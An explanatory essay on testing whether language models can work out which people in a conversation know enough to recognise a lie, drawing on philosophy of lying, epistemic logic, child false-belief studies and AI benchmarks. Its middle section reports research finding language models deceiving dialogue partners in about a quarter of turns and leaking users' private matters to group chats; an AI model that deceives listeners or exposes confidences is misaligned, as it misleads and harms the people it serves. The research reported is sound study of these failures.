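# Measuring Who Could Recognise a Lie in a Conversation

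## What is being measured when we ask who could recognise a lie?

When somebody lies in a group, the people present usually know different things. One may have heard the truth an hour earlier, while another has only the liar's word. Researchers use this difference to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads a conversation and names the participants who know enough to recognise a particular statement as a lie. To answer, it needs some form of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, know, want or intend.

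In an invented example, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev work together. While Ben is out of the room, Ana tells Cleo that she does not want to go to the dinner Ben is planning for Saturday, and that she wants to spare his feelings. Dev then comes in, and Ana mentions to him and Cleo that she is free on Saturday. Dev leaves. Ben then returns and invites Ana to the dinner, and she tells him that she cannot come because she must work on Saturday. Cleo is still in the room and hears her.

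| | Knows Ana's Saturday is free | Knows she wants to spare Ben's feelings | Heard her say she must work | Could recognise the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes (she said it) | yes, trivially |
| Ben | no | no | yes | no |
| Cleo | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dev | yes | no | no | only if someone repeats it to him |

Cleo can recognise the lie because she heard both the truth and the statement that contradicts it. Ben heard nothing that conflicts with Ana's excuse, so he has no grounds for rejecting it, however clever he is. Dev knows the fact that would expose the lie, but he left before Ana told it, so he has nothing to recognise. If Ben complains to him the next day that Ana has to work on Saturdays, Dev will have both pieces of information. Whether a test should count Dev therefore depends on the exact wording of its question, and the conditions for "enough information"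 need to be stated more carefully than they are in this table.

None of this reasoning uses Ana's tone, her face or her choice of words. It uses only a record of who was there when.

### What makes the statement a lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to get a hearer to believe it. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives a similar, traditional definition with four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. Philosophers dispute each condition, but Ana's excuse meets all four.

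Two consequences of the definition matter here. The first is that whether someone lied depends more on what they believed than on the facts. The encyclopedia's example comes from Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but it turns out to be true. On the traditional definition, he still lied. Conversely, if Ana had misread her work schedule and sincerely thought she was on duty, her statement would be false but she would not be lying.

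The other consequence is that a lie does not need to succeed. If Ana tried the same excuse on Cleo, hoping to persuade her, Cleo would not believe it, but Ana would still have lied. Whether Ana lied depends only on what she said, believed and intended, while whether anyone could tell has to be answered separately for each person in the room.

Ana's lie is a white lie, one told to spare someone's feelings or keep relations smooth. White lies are still lies and do deceive. The encyclopedia distinguishes them from polite untruths, such as a servant's "Madam is not at home" to a visitor who understands that Madam does not wish to see him. Nobody intends the visitor to believe the literal words, so on the traditional definition the servant is not lying. Ana, however, intends Ben to believe her excuse. Her motive makes it a white lie, but Dev doesn't know that motive. If he heard the excuse second-hand,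 he could work out that it conflicts with what she told him, but not that she meant it kindly.

### Who has which information

Information access means whether a participant saw, heard or was told a piece of information. It is defined for a particular person and a particular fact, so Dev can have access to the fact that Ana's Saturday is free but not to her reasons. An information asymmetry (some papers say epistemic asymmetry) exists when participants in the same conversation have access to different information. Ana's lie depends on such an asymmetry, because her excuse could hardly have worked if Ben had been in the room when she said that her Saturday was free.

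Access shapes people's beliefs, which can be first-order or second-order. A first-order belief is about the world, such as Ben's belief that Ana must work on Saturday. A second-order belief is about somebody else's belief, such as Ana's belief that Ben believes her. Recognising a lie, rather than just a falsehood, requires a second-order belief, because Cleo has to judge what Ana herself thinks about Saturday. This is easy for Cleo because she heard the truth from Ana, and so learned both that Ana is free and that Ana knows it. If Cleo had learned it from a rota on the wall, she would know that the excuse was false but might still wonder whether Ana had made a mistake.

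The model taking the test usually receives the whole transcript, including the parts that Ben and Dev missed. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) call such a model an omniscient observer in *FANToM*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built on conversations that people leave and rejoin. The model sees Ana say that she is free and, some lines later, that she must work. Ben missed the earlier lines, so a correct answer about him has to leave them out. A model that answers from its own reading will list Ben among those who could recognise the lie. A model may also make the opposite mistake and leave out Cleo, reasoning that people fall for lies.

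### Three tasks that share a name

People use "lie detection" to mean at least three different tasks, and they can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

Judging whether a statement is a lie is a different task from judging which participants could recognise it as one. For Ana's excuse, the omniscient reader can do the first by comparing two lines of the transcript, without considering what anyone else knew. The second requires the reader to check what each participant had access to, and the answer is a set of names. Deception detectability refers to whether a particular participant could recognise a particular statement as a lie.

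*TactfulToM* (Liu, Pretty and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of white lies in conversation, includes two related questions. The first asks whether what the liar told the target was true. The second repeats that question and then asks for all the characters who know the correct answer. A model can pass one and fail the other. For example, it may correctly answer that Ana does not have to work, but wrongly include Ben among the characters who know this.

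The remaining job is to catch lies that a model tells. Here the model is the suspect, and the researcher or a second model does the judging. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, had pairs of models talk to each other, for instance as the seller and the buyer of a house. One had private information and a goal, and the other listened without any prompt to be suspicious. Several of the measures they compared score the speaker's utterances one by one, by asking a judging model whether each is false or deceptive. Their own measure, belief misalignment, looks at the listener. It lists the relevant facts as true (1) or false (0), estimates how strongly the listener believes each of them before and after the conversation, and computes

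misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) ÷ number of the speaker's utterances

where "distance" adds up the gaps between belief and fact. A positive score means that the speaker left the listener further from the truth. The measure agreed with human judgements of deception more closely than the others they tried. Across eight models, they found deceptive behaviour in about 26% of dialogue turns even when the instructions looked harmless.

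This measure is close to the question about participants, since both concern what a listener ends up believing. The statement "Ana must work on Saturday" is false, so its value is 0. Suppose that Ben starts out undecided, at 0.5, and moves to 0.9 when he hears Ana say it. This puts him 0.4 further from the truth, which is his misalignment. Cleo hears it too but stays at 0, so her misalignment is 0. The measure records that the lie worked on Ben and failed on Cleo, which is what one wants to know about a speaker's effect. It does not record whether either of them had the means to recognise the lie. If Cleo were gullible and let Ana talk her out of the truth she had heard, she would score like Ben, although she would have the same information as before. The formal model behind the measure also assumes a naive listener, who assigns a high probability to whatever the speaker states. That is a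 reasonable simplification for studying deceivers, but it leaves out the differences between Ben and Cleo that matter for detectability.

From here on, the subject is who could recognise the lie. Characters in a conversation tell the lies, and the model under test reads the conversation.

### Why a model in a group conversation needs this judgement

Software now puts models in much the same position as the omniscient reader of an exam question. Claude can join a company's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, as a team member. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), anyone in a channel can give it tasks, and it retains relevant information from the channels it is in. Suppose such an assistant has read the exchange in which Ana confided in Cleo, and Ben then asks it, in front of everyone, to suggest a date for his dinner. "Saturday works, Ana is free" is accurate and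 helpful, but it exposes Ana. The assistant has assumed that Ben knew a fact from its own record, which he never saw. Perhaps Ben ought to know, but the assistant can weigh the ethical question of whether to help keep a white lie going only after working out that he does not already know.

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how models handle mixed audiences. It uses 562 workplace group chats in which an assistant speaks for one employee and has notes on that person's private affairs, such as an illness or a visa problem. A colleague asks a legitimate question, and the researchers check whether the reply reveals the private matter. They ran each item twice, once telling the model that only the person asking would see its reply and once with the whole group as audience. Six of the seven models leaked more to the group. The leak rate rose from about 10% to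 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 14% to 27% for GPT-5.5.

Poor tracking of who knows what may not explain this rise, because a note in that comparison told the model which participants should not receive the information, so it did not have to infer much about anyone's knowledge. The researchers therefore added a set of simpler probes, one of which asks which users already know the sensitive fact, and assigned each leak to the easiest probe that the model failed on the same item. Among the Llama models, most leaks were assigned to a more basic failure, losing track of who was in the conversation. With the two proprietary models, most leaks were either assigned to a misjudgement of what suited the group as a whole or occurred on items where the model failed none of the probes. Poor tracking of who knows what is therefore one cause of leaks, but apparently not the main one in the stronger models.

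Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, comes closer to the case of Ben. The "curse of knowledge" is psychologists' term for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when thinking about someone who knows less. In one scene, a model speaks as a game character who understands no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model can translate the sentence, but the character should not understand it. Every scene has a twin with a different object in a different place. To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang takes the share of replies that mention the scene's own secret and subtracts the share that mention the twin's.

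Across 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, this difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech the character could not hear. When asked in a separate prompt whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. They gave the secret away just as often in the scenes where they answered correctly.

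Newer proprietary models mostly avoid this. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below one point in the main conditions, while still passing on what their characters were entitled to know. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reached 26 points when the scene merely listed the languages the character speaks, though a higher reasoning setting reduced that to 3. In a related set of scenes about unheard speech, trivial changes to the wording and layout of the input raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Sonnet from 0.5 to 13, but the other four proprietary models' results did not change.

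These results limit what a "who knows?" question can establish. If a model wrongly lists Ben, it has misjudged what he knows and would keep Ana's plans from him only by luck. Even if it correctly leaves him out, it may still reveal them in its next message. Zhang succeeded by giving the model only what its character had perceived, so that it had no information the character lacked. This suits a model that plays one character at a time, but an assistant in a shared channel writes a single reply that Ana, Ben and Cleo will all read, often using information that only some of them have seen, so it has to track who has seen what.

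## What counts as enough information to recognise a lie?

Dev knew that Ana was free on Saturday, but he never heard her say otherwise. Deciding whether someone in his position had enough information to recognise her lie requires exact definitions of what a lie is and what a hearer must believe to recognise one. Dynamic epistemic logic, which studies how announcements change people's beliefs, provides a notation for both.

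### A lie in the notation of belief

In this notation, B_a p means that person a believes p, and ¬ means "not". Let p be the statement "Ana must work on Saturday", with a for Ana and b for Ben. Then B_a ¬p means that Ana believes she does not have to work. B_b B_a p is a second-order belief, meaning that Ben believes that Ana believes she must work. Logicians use belief here rather than knowledge because a successful lie leaves its hearer with a false belief, and nobody can know something false.

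The logician van Ditmarsch, in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, sorts announcements by what the speaker believes (∨ means "or"):

| Ana says p, and she | Precondition | Kind of announcement |
|---|---|---|
| believes p | B_a p | truthful |
| believes that p is false | B_a ¬p | lying |
| has no belief either way | ¬(B_a p ∨ B_a ¬p) | bluffing |

If Ana had not looked at her schedule, her excuse would be a bluff rather than a lie. The difference is small. If she had instead said "I believe I have to work", she would be lying, because she knows she doesn't believe it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers would call the bluff a lie too.

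The precondition for lying does not require Ana to intend that Ben believe her. Van Ditmarsch leaves intention out on purpose, to concentrate on what lies do to beliefs, so his account also covers a sarcastic remark that nobody is supposed to believe. Even without intention, the precondition departs from some earlier models of communication. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) gives the example of FIPA-ACL, a language for messages between software agents. In FIPA-ACL, an agent may inform another of something only if the sender believes it, so a well-formed inform message cannot be a lie. The paper points to the logics of lying as the way to lift this restriction.

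Van Ditmarsch considers two further conditions for Ana to lie to Ben: that he does not already believe that she is free (¬B_b ¬p), or that she believes this about him (B_a ¬B_b ¬p). Van Ditmarsch leaves both out because a speaker may not know whether they hold, and we would still call what she says a lie.

A number puzzle that he analyses shows why. Anne and Bill each hear a whispered whole number, zero or higher, and both know that their numbers are one apart. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says, "I know your number." This is a lie, since for all she knows Bill has 1 or 3. If Bill had 1, he would believe her, because he would think she might have 0, the only number that would let her work out his. But he has 3, so he knows she has 2 or 4. Neither would tell her his number, so he recognises the lie at once. Anne could not tell beforehand whether Bill would believe her, and it would be strange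 if that determined whether she had lied.

The omission also matters for detectability. If a lie required an addressee who did not know better, the definition would already settle whether Ben had the information to see through Ana's excuse.

The extra condition does return when van Ditmarsch considers what a lie needs in order to succeed. He suggests, tentatively, the following precondition, in which ∧ means "and" and C_ab means that a and b commonly believe something:

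B_a ¬p ∧ ¬B_b ¬p ∧ C_ab((B_a p ∨ B_a ¬p) ∧ ¬(B_b p ∨ B_b ¬p))

Ana believes that p is false, and Ben considers p possible. Both take it for granted that she has a view about her Saturday and he has none. This is the information asymmetry of the original story, with the addition that both are aware of it.

### The same words, different hearers

In this logic a person believes whatever holds in every situation that he considers possible. Before Ana gives her excuse, Ben considers two situations possible: she must work and knows it, or she is free and knows it. When she says that she must work, a credulous Ben discards every situation in which she does not believe her own words:

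R′_b = R_b ∩ (S × ⟦B_a p⟧)

Here S is the set of situations, R_b links each situation to those that Ben considers possible in it, and ⟦B_a p⟧ is the set of situations in which Ana believes p. The update leaves Ben with only one of his two possibilities, so he now believes that Ana must work and that she believes it. Ana's beliefs don't change. The update is the same whether or not she was lying, so Ben can't tell the lie from an honest statement.

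Ben no longer considers his actual situation, in which Ana is free, to be possible. For this reason, *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026), a work on logics that tolerate contradictions, uses the same kind of update for lies.

The rule fails for Cleo because Ana believes that she is free in every situation that Cleo considers possible, so Cleo would have to discard them all. She would then believe everything, including contradictions, because no situation would be left as a counterexample. Van Ditmarsch offers two repairs. In one, a sceptical hearer rejects any announcement that contradicts what he already believes. In the other, the hearer ranks situations by how plausible they are and gives up an old belief to accept the new one.

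A sceptic who rejects Ana's excuse still doesn't know whether she is mistaken, bluffing or lying. Van Ditmarsch describes a charitable addressee who rules out lying and concludes that the speaker believes what she said but is wrong (¬p ∧ B_a p). If Ana was lying, this hearer would be right about Saturday but would wrongly think her sincere. In the version with rankings, the hearer considers honesty the most plausible explanation of an announcement, then bluffing, then lying.

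These rules predict what hearers will believe, which is a poor guide to what they could recognise. Suppose that Ben accepts the excuse and Dev later tells him that Ana is free. If Ben is a sceptic in this sense, he rejects Dev's statement because it contradicts what he now believes. If Dev had spoken first, Ben would have rejected Ana's excuse instead. Ben's conclusion depends on which statement he hears first, even though he ends up with the same information either way.

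### From a falsehood to a lie

Suppose a fifth colleague, Eve, comes in with Ben and hears the excuse too. The employer has told Eve that the office is closed on Saturday and that nobody will be working, so she knows Ana's statement is false. But Eve does not know whether Ana has heard about the closure, so she cannot yet recognise the statement as a lie. Ana might have made an honest mistake by going by an old schedule.

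The notation keeps these apart. With e for Eve, B_e(¬p ∧ B_a p) means that she believes Ana is mistaken, and B_e B_a ¬p means that she believes Ana is lying. Her information gives her only B_e ¬p, which is compatible with both. Cleo heard about Saturday from Ana herself, and so knows what Ana believes. Cleo also knows something that the notation cannot express, since it leaves out intentions: Ana wants to spare Ben's feelings. That makes three levels of recognition:

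1. Falsehood: the person knows that the statement is false.
2. Lie: the person knows that the speaker believes it is false.
3. Motive: the person knows why the speaker told it.

Someone who reaches only the level of the lie can tell that Ana deceived Ben, but not whether the lie was white or selfish. The traditional definition of a lie also requires Ana to intend Ben to believe her, and a bystander who knows that she is free might wonder whether she is joking. This uncertainty hardly matters when she gives a flat excuse to someone who has no reason to doubt it.

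The word "knows" matters because a colleague who assumes that everyone lies about work would correctly believe that Ana is lying, but would have no more information than Ben. Van Ditmarsch similarly points out that hearers who have beliefs but no knowledge cannot reliably tell a liar from someone who is mistaken, because they may be wrong about the facts and about what the speaker believes. Bill can tell the difference because he and Anne both know the puzzle's rules, which leave no room for an honest mistake. Office conversations rarely have such rules, so Eve needs other evidence, such as hearing Ana mention the closure.

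A person must also have heard the statement, or heard about it, and must have had evidence against it by the time in question. In van Ditmarsch's logic, every announcement reaches all the other people in the model instantly and without error, but Dev had left the room. The time must be specified because people keep learning things, and Ben may find out on Sunday. Ana need not have been speaking to the person, because a bystander like Cleo can recognise a lie told to somebody else. Whether a speaker can lie to someone she is not addressing is a separate question, on which philosophers disagree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

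At the moment when Ana gives Ben her excuse, the five conditions come out as follows.

| | Heard the excuse | Had evidence against it | Knows it is false | Knows Ana believes it false | Knows why she said it | Could recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes (said it) | yes | yes | yes | yes | everything, trivially |
| Ben | yes | no | no | no | no | nothing |
| Cleo | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | the lie and its motive |
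| Dev | no | yes | only once he hears of it | only once he hears of it | no | nothing yet; later, the lie |
| Eve | yes | yes | yes | no | no | a falsehood |

Whether Dev and Eve belong in the answer depends on how the question is worded. The correct answer to "Who knows whether Ana has to work on Saturday?" is Ana, Cleo, Dev and Eve, but only Ana and Cleo are correct for "Who can tell that Ana is lying to Ben?" TactfulToM's lie detectability question is closer to the first, because it asks who knows whether the liar's statement was true.

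### Lies that everyone can see through

In a variant of the story, Ben is standing in the doorway while Ana confides in Cleo. If Ana does not notice him, her later excuse is an ordinary lie that fails. If they exchange a glance and she still tells him that she must work, her excuse is what philosophers call a bald-faced lie, in which the speaker takes it to be common knowledge that what she says is false. *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive* (2021) gives the example of a gambler who denies gambling to his wife after she has caught him with that afternoon's betting tickets.

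Ben overheard the truth in both versions and could recognise the lie in both. The versions differ only in what Ana believes about him. Ben does not consider her excuse possible in either version, so ¬B_b ¬p fails in both. B_a ¬B_b ¬p (Ana believes that Ben considers her excuse possible) holds when she has not seen him and fails when she has.

Whether the bald-faced version is a lie depends on whether lying requires an intention to deceive. The standard example, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes from the philosopher Thomas Carson. A student tells a dean that he did not cheat in an exam. The dean knows that he did, and the student knows that the dean knows, but the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson counts the denial as a lie and drops the intention to deceive from his definition. So does Roy Sorensen, who defines lying as asserting what one does not believe.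 Sorensen counts a statement as an assertion if someone with access to it alone might believe it. The dean would not believe the student's denial, but an outsider with as little information as Ben had in the original story might.

Other philosophers keep the requirement that a liar intends to deceive and try to reconcile it with bald-faced lies. Harris argues in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies* that some of these lies are irrational attempts to deceive and others are indirect ways of performing other speech acts. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023) suggest in *Don't be deceived* that the usual analysis overlooks one hearer, the university department. The student cannot fool the dean as a person, but he can fool the department, whose procedure treats anyone who does not confess as innocent. They reply to the objection that a department has no beliefs to manipulate by saying that people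 routinely attribute beliefs to courts and agencies to make sense of their decisions.

Experiments give this view some support. In several studies, participants judged typical bald-faced lies to be lies, and in some of those studies they also judged them deceptive. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska discuss an exception, in which speakers want a sign such as blushing to give the truth away. Participants called these statements lies but did not think the speakers intended to deceive. The two philosophers suspect that participants were judging only the literal words, and doubt that such cases are lies.

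This dispute matters little for detectability. The dean has the same information whether or not the student's denial counts as a lie, and everyone in the room could see through it. That makes bald-faced lies weak test items, because a model that ignores what each person knows and answers from its own reading of the transcript will get them right.

### True statements meant as lies

In Sartre's story, the prisoner lied when he sent his interrogators to the cemetery, even though his comrade was hiding there. A cellmate who had heard the prisoner say that the comrade was with his cousins could recognise the lie, even though the statement was true. The three levels therefore don't always come in order, because a person can recognise a lie without first recognising a falsehood. Someone who had seen the comrade in the cemetery would know that the statement was true, and might take the prisoner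 for an honest informer.

The same can happen to Ana if a manager has just put her down for Saturday without her knowledge. Her excuse is then true, but it is still a lie. Cleo can recognise the lie from what Ana told her, while the manager, who knows the schedule, cannot. Asking who knows whether Ana has to work would therefore identify the manager and miss Cleo, who wrongly believes that Ana is free on Saturday.

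Language models appear prone to this confusion. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Klinger and Sassenberg (2025) asked people to write arguments for given statements and to report whether they believed them. They labelled a text deceptive if it went against its writer's belief, whether or not it was factually correct. The models they tested performed near chance on these texts. The large language models classified most of the texts as truthful, and the reasons they gave often treated factual correctness as a sign of honesty. The low scores are unsurprising, since the arguments were the only evidence the models had of what the writers believed. The mistaken reasons are more relevant here, because a model that reasons this way in a conversation test will check Ana's excuse against the schedule when it should check it against what she told Cleo.

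*True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies a different phenomenon with a confusingly similar name: false statements that become true because someone announces them. In one example, two friends are undecided about going to a party. Someone falsely tells each of them that the other is going, and so both go. These statements were false when they were made, whereas the prisoner's was true. A person who knew that both friends were undecided could have recognised the falsehood then, but anyone who only checks the guest list afterwards will find nothing wrong. A question about such a case therefore has to be about the moment of speaking.

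A true statement can also deceive without being a lie. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that he has been ill for two weeks, which is true, although she had a date with him the night before. Mary believes what she says, so her announcement is truthful in van Ditmarsch's sense and there is no lie to detect, although a friend who saw the couple together could recognise that she is misleading John.

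### Evidence that nobody stated

Cleo's case was easy because Ana told her outright that she was free. Suppose Ana had said only, "I'm on a train to my sister's all Saturday." Cleo could still infer that Ana was not working, even though nobody had told her so.

In the logic, it makes no difference whether an agent is told something or infers it, because agents are perfectly rational and believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Bill recognises Anne's lie entirely by inference, from his own number and the rules. Real listeners miss some consequences of what they believe. Van Ditmarsch acknowledges as a limitation that his approach does not model people who believe two things and fail to put them together, or the effort of checking what someone says. His agents also either believe a lie completely or do not believe it at all.

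A test writer therefore has to decide how much reasoning to count. Answers are easy to check if the test counts only what someone said aloud, but that would exclude Bill, who has conclusive evidence. Counting everything that follows would include people who could recognise a lie only after an hour of working it out. Since the question is what a person is in a position to recognise, it seems reasonable to count short inferences from what the person heard and what everybody in the conversation takes for granted.

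The listener must also be able to infer that the speaker knows the statement is false. Ana's remark about the train shows both that she will not be at work and that she knows it, because she made the remark herself. If Cleo had instead noticed a train ticket for Saturday on Ana's desk, she would have to assume that the ticket was Ana's, that Ana still meant to use it, and that Ana had not been called in to work since buying it. Each assumption is plausible, but an inference that depends on all three gives Cleo grounds for suspicion, not enough information to recognise a lie.

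## How do psychologists test whether someone tracks who saw what?

Ben accepts Ana's excuse because he was out of the room when she told Cleo the truth. Developmental psychologists have tested whether children account for this kind of absence since Wimmer and Perner's *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1983). In the best-known story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi didn't see his mother move it. Psychologists call this a false-belief task. The child sees a change that another person misses, and has to say what that person believes.

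Wimmer and Perner used two such stories and counted the children who answered correctly both times. None of the three- to four-year-olds did, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Poor memory explains few of the failures, because when the four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of cases.

The study also tested children's understanding of deception. In the next part of each story, the main character wanted either to tell a friend where the object was or to mislead a rival. If Maxi wants to mislead a rival, he will name somewhere other than the cupboard, where he thinks the chocolate is. The place he names is where the chocolate really is, so, like Sartre's prisoner, he tells the truth while meaning to lie. Children who had predicted the search correctly also got this part right 85% of the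 time, whatever their age. A different group heard a story about two characters with conflicting goals and had to work out for themselves that one of them was lying. Four- to five-year-olds recognised the lie 28% of the time, and five- to six-year-olds 94% of the time.

The version most people know uses two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to her box, and Sally returns. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) asked three questions about this scene:

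- Belief: where will Sally look for her marble?
- Reality: where is the marble really?
- Memory: where was the marble in the beginning?

The reality question tests whether the child noticed the move, and the memory question tests whether the child remembers the starting place. A child who answers both correctly but says Sally will look in the box knows these facts but has not kept Sally's information separate from their own. All the children passed both control questions. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing children (about four and a half years old on average) were right on both trials, as were 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome (about eleven), but only 4 of 20 autistic children (about twelve). The autistic group had a higher average mental age than the group with Down's syndrome, so general ability does not explain the gap.

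Failing the task does not prove that a child lacks the concept of false belief. Bloom and German (2000) note that the child must also follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both hiding places, and understand that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should look.

Passing the false-belief task may also prove less than it seems to. Some psychologists suspect that young children use a short cut: someone who cannot see a thing does not know where it is, and someone who does not know will get it wrong. A child using this short cut would predict that Sally will look in the basket without attributing any belief to her. The same short cut would give the wrong answer about Dev, who is out of the room but remembers that Ana is free. Researchers check for it with control stories in which the character's belief is true, and some children who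 pass the false-belief task fail these. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) attributed the failures to the oddness of the question, because an adult who asks something so obvious seems to want a different answer. When they removed the oddness, the failures disappeared. This is evidence against the short cut, though the debate continues.

### When someone secretly sees the change

*Second-order false-belief tasks* (Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya, 2016) describes a harder version, in which Sally peeks through the keyhole and sees Anne move the marble without Anne noticing. The experimenter asks where Anne thinks Sally will look. The answer is the basket, because Anne wrongly believes that Sally still thinks the marble is there. Children usually answer correctly from about the age of six. Sally is in the same position as Ben in the doorway, who overhears Ana confiding in Cleo and then listens to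 her excuse.

To tell a lie, a child only has to understand that someone else can hold a false belief. To keep it up, the child must also consider what the hearer thinks the child knows. *It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an adult asks a child not to peek at a toy and then leaves the room. Most children peek, and many deny it. When asked to guess what the toy is, those under five often name it correctly and give themselves away. Children get better at feigning ignorance between six and eight, and earlier research linked this skill to second-order reasoning.

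A child may be able to tell a lie but not keep it up. *Deceptive behaviour in autism* (Bagnall, Russell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed similar experiments in which between 50% and 93% of the autistic children peeked and lied about it. In three of the studies, significantly fewer autistic children than typically developing children answered the follow-up question by pretending not to know what the object was. The share of autistic children who did so ranged from 7% of 14 children to 62.5% of eight. Another study found no difference between the groups.

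A wrong answer to the standard second-order question is hard to interpret, because a child who says "the box" may be reporting either where the marble is or where Sally thinks it is. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used stories in which these two errors produce different answers. In one, Murat leaves his chocolate in a drawer. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box, not noticing that he sees her through the window. Later, while both are away, their mother moves it to the TV stand. The experimenter asks where Ayla thinks Murat will look.

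| Answer | What the child has reported | Level of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| TV stand | where the chocolate is | zero-order |
| Toy box | where Murat thinks it is | first-order |
| Drawer | where Ayla thinks Murat thinks it is | second-order |

Arslan and colleagues wrote two computer models of how a child learns to choose among these levels, and derived predictions from them before testing any children. Both models receive only the feedback "correct" or "wrong". The first uses reinforcement learning, so a wrong answer lowers the value of the strategy that produced it. Until this model masters second-order reasoning, it switches between zero-order and first-order answers. The second model stores past attempts in memory and responds to "wrong" by adding the next level up. A simulated child who can already reason at the first order, but has little practice at the second, should therefore give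 first-order answers.

The researchers then tested 79 Dutch five- and six-year-olds on two stories each. They excluded seven who got both right, because they were studying errors. Among the other 72, 17% of answers were correct. (Including the seven would raise this to about a quarter.) Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% zero-order, as the step-by-step model predicted. Most of these children had therefore taken Murat's perspective but had not gone on to consider what Ayla thought about it.

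The pattern may not hold for all children. Arslan and colleagues cite preliminary results from low-income preschools in which 60% of answers were zero-order and only about 20% first-order. They suggest this difference may be because their own sample came from a high-achieving school in a well-off area. They also asked where Murat would look just before asking what Ayla thought, so some children may have repeated their previous answer. They doubt this, because the preschool results show no such effect.

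### The liar's state of mind

Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya (2020), in *Being deceived*, compare the four best-known second-order tasks. All four depend on what they call a principle of inertia, which says that people keep a belief until they get information to the contrary. In their earlier paper, Braüner and colleagues show that the child has to apply this principle from Anne's perspective. Anne thinks that Sally has seen nothing new, so she expects Sally to go on believing that the marble is in the basket. The logical proof that solves the first-order task reappears as part of the proof that solves the second-order one.

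The tasks differ in whether the world changes or only somebody's belief about it, and in whether one character deceives the other.

| Task | What changes | Who is wrong about the other's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ice-cream | the world: a van moves | both |
| Bake-sale | only beliefs about what is on sale | both |
| Sally-Anne with keyhole | the world: the marble moves | only Anne |
| Puppy | only beliefs about a present | only the mother |

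Braüner and colleagues count the last two as deception, since one character knows what the other believes and the other does not know this. The puppy story also contains an outright lie. A mother who has hidden a puppy for her son's birthday tells him that he is getting a toy. He then finds the puppy without her knowing.

The analysis also turned up a feature that Braüner and colleagues found puzzling. In every task, the character in question attributes to the other a belief that she herself knows to be false. With φ for "the marble is in the basket", Anne ends up with

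B_anne ¬φ ∧ B_anne B_sally φ

A liar who thinks her lie has worked is in the same state of mind. Ana believes she is free on Saturday, and she thinks Ben believes she must work. In the keyhole case, the liar is also wrong about what her audience believes.

*Being deceived* argues that this built-in false belief is important to the design of the tasks. One reason is that if Anne thought the marble was in the basket, a child could give the right answer by reporting Anne's belief, without considering what Anne thinks about Sally.

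### Judging and catching lies

The psychologist Francesca Happé's Strange Stories, published in 1994, are short scenes in which people say things that are not literally true, and the reader has to explain why. In a white-lie story, Helen has been hoping for a rabbit for Christmas but unwraps a set of encyclopaedias. When her parents ask how she likes it, she says it is just what she wanted. The tester then asks whether what Helen said was true and why she said it. TactfulToM tests language models with similar questions.

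The first question can be answered by comparing Helen's words with her wishes, so it tests only whether the reader can tell that what she said is false. The second tests whether the reader understands her motive. According to the review *Theory of mind*, autistic people have more trouble than comparison groups in explaining the stories by what the characters think or want. Neither question is about Helen's parents, who have only her word to go on, so a reader could explain that she lied to be kind without considering whether her parents could detect the lie.

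Other experiments put the child in the hearer's place. In *Epistemology for Beginners*, Mascaro and Morin (2015) pretended to hide a coin in one of two boxes. A puppet announced which box it was in, and the experimenter said that this was not true. Ten of 13 two-year-olds chose the puppet's box anyway. When the experimenter instead told them which box the coin was not in, 11 of the 13 chose the other one, so they could handle the negation. Very young children may not understand the word "true", but later experiments in the paper showed that three-year-olds can treat assertions as false. Mascaro and Morin suggest that children's trust in what people tell them masks this ability. If so, a child can accept a statement despite having enough information to reject it, like the gullible Cleo whom Ana talks out of the truth.

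Children may also recognise that a statement is false but misjudge the speaker. Yeter and colleagues cite a study in which four- to six-year-olds called a well-meant false statement a lie. Unlike Eve, these children did not consider whether the speaker knew it was false.

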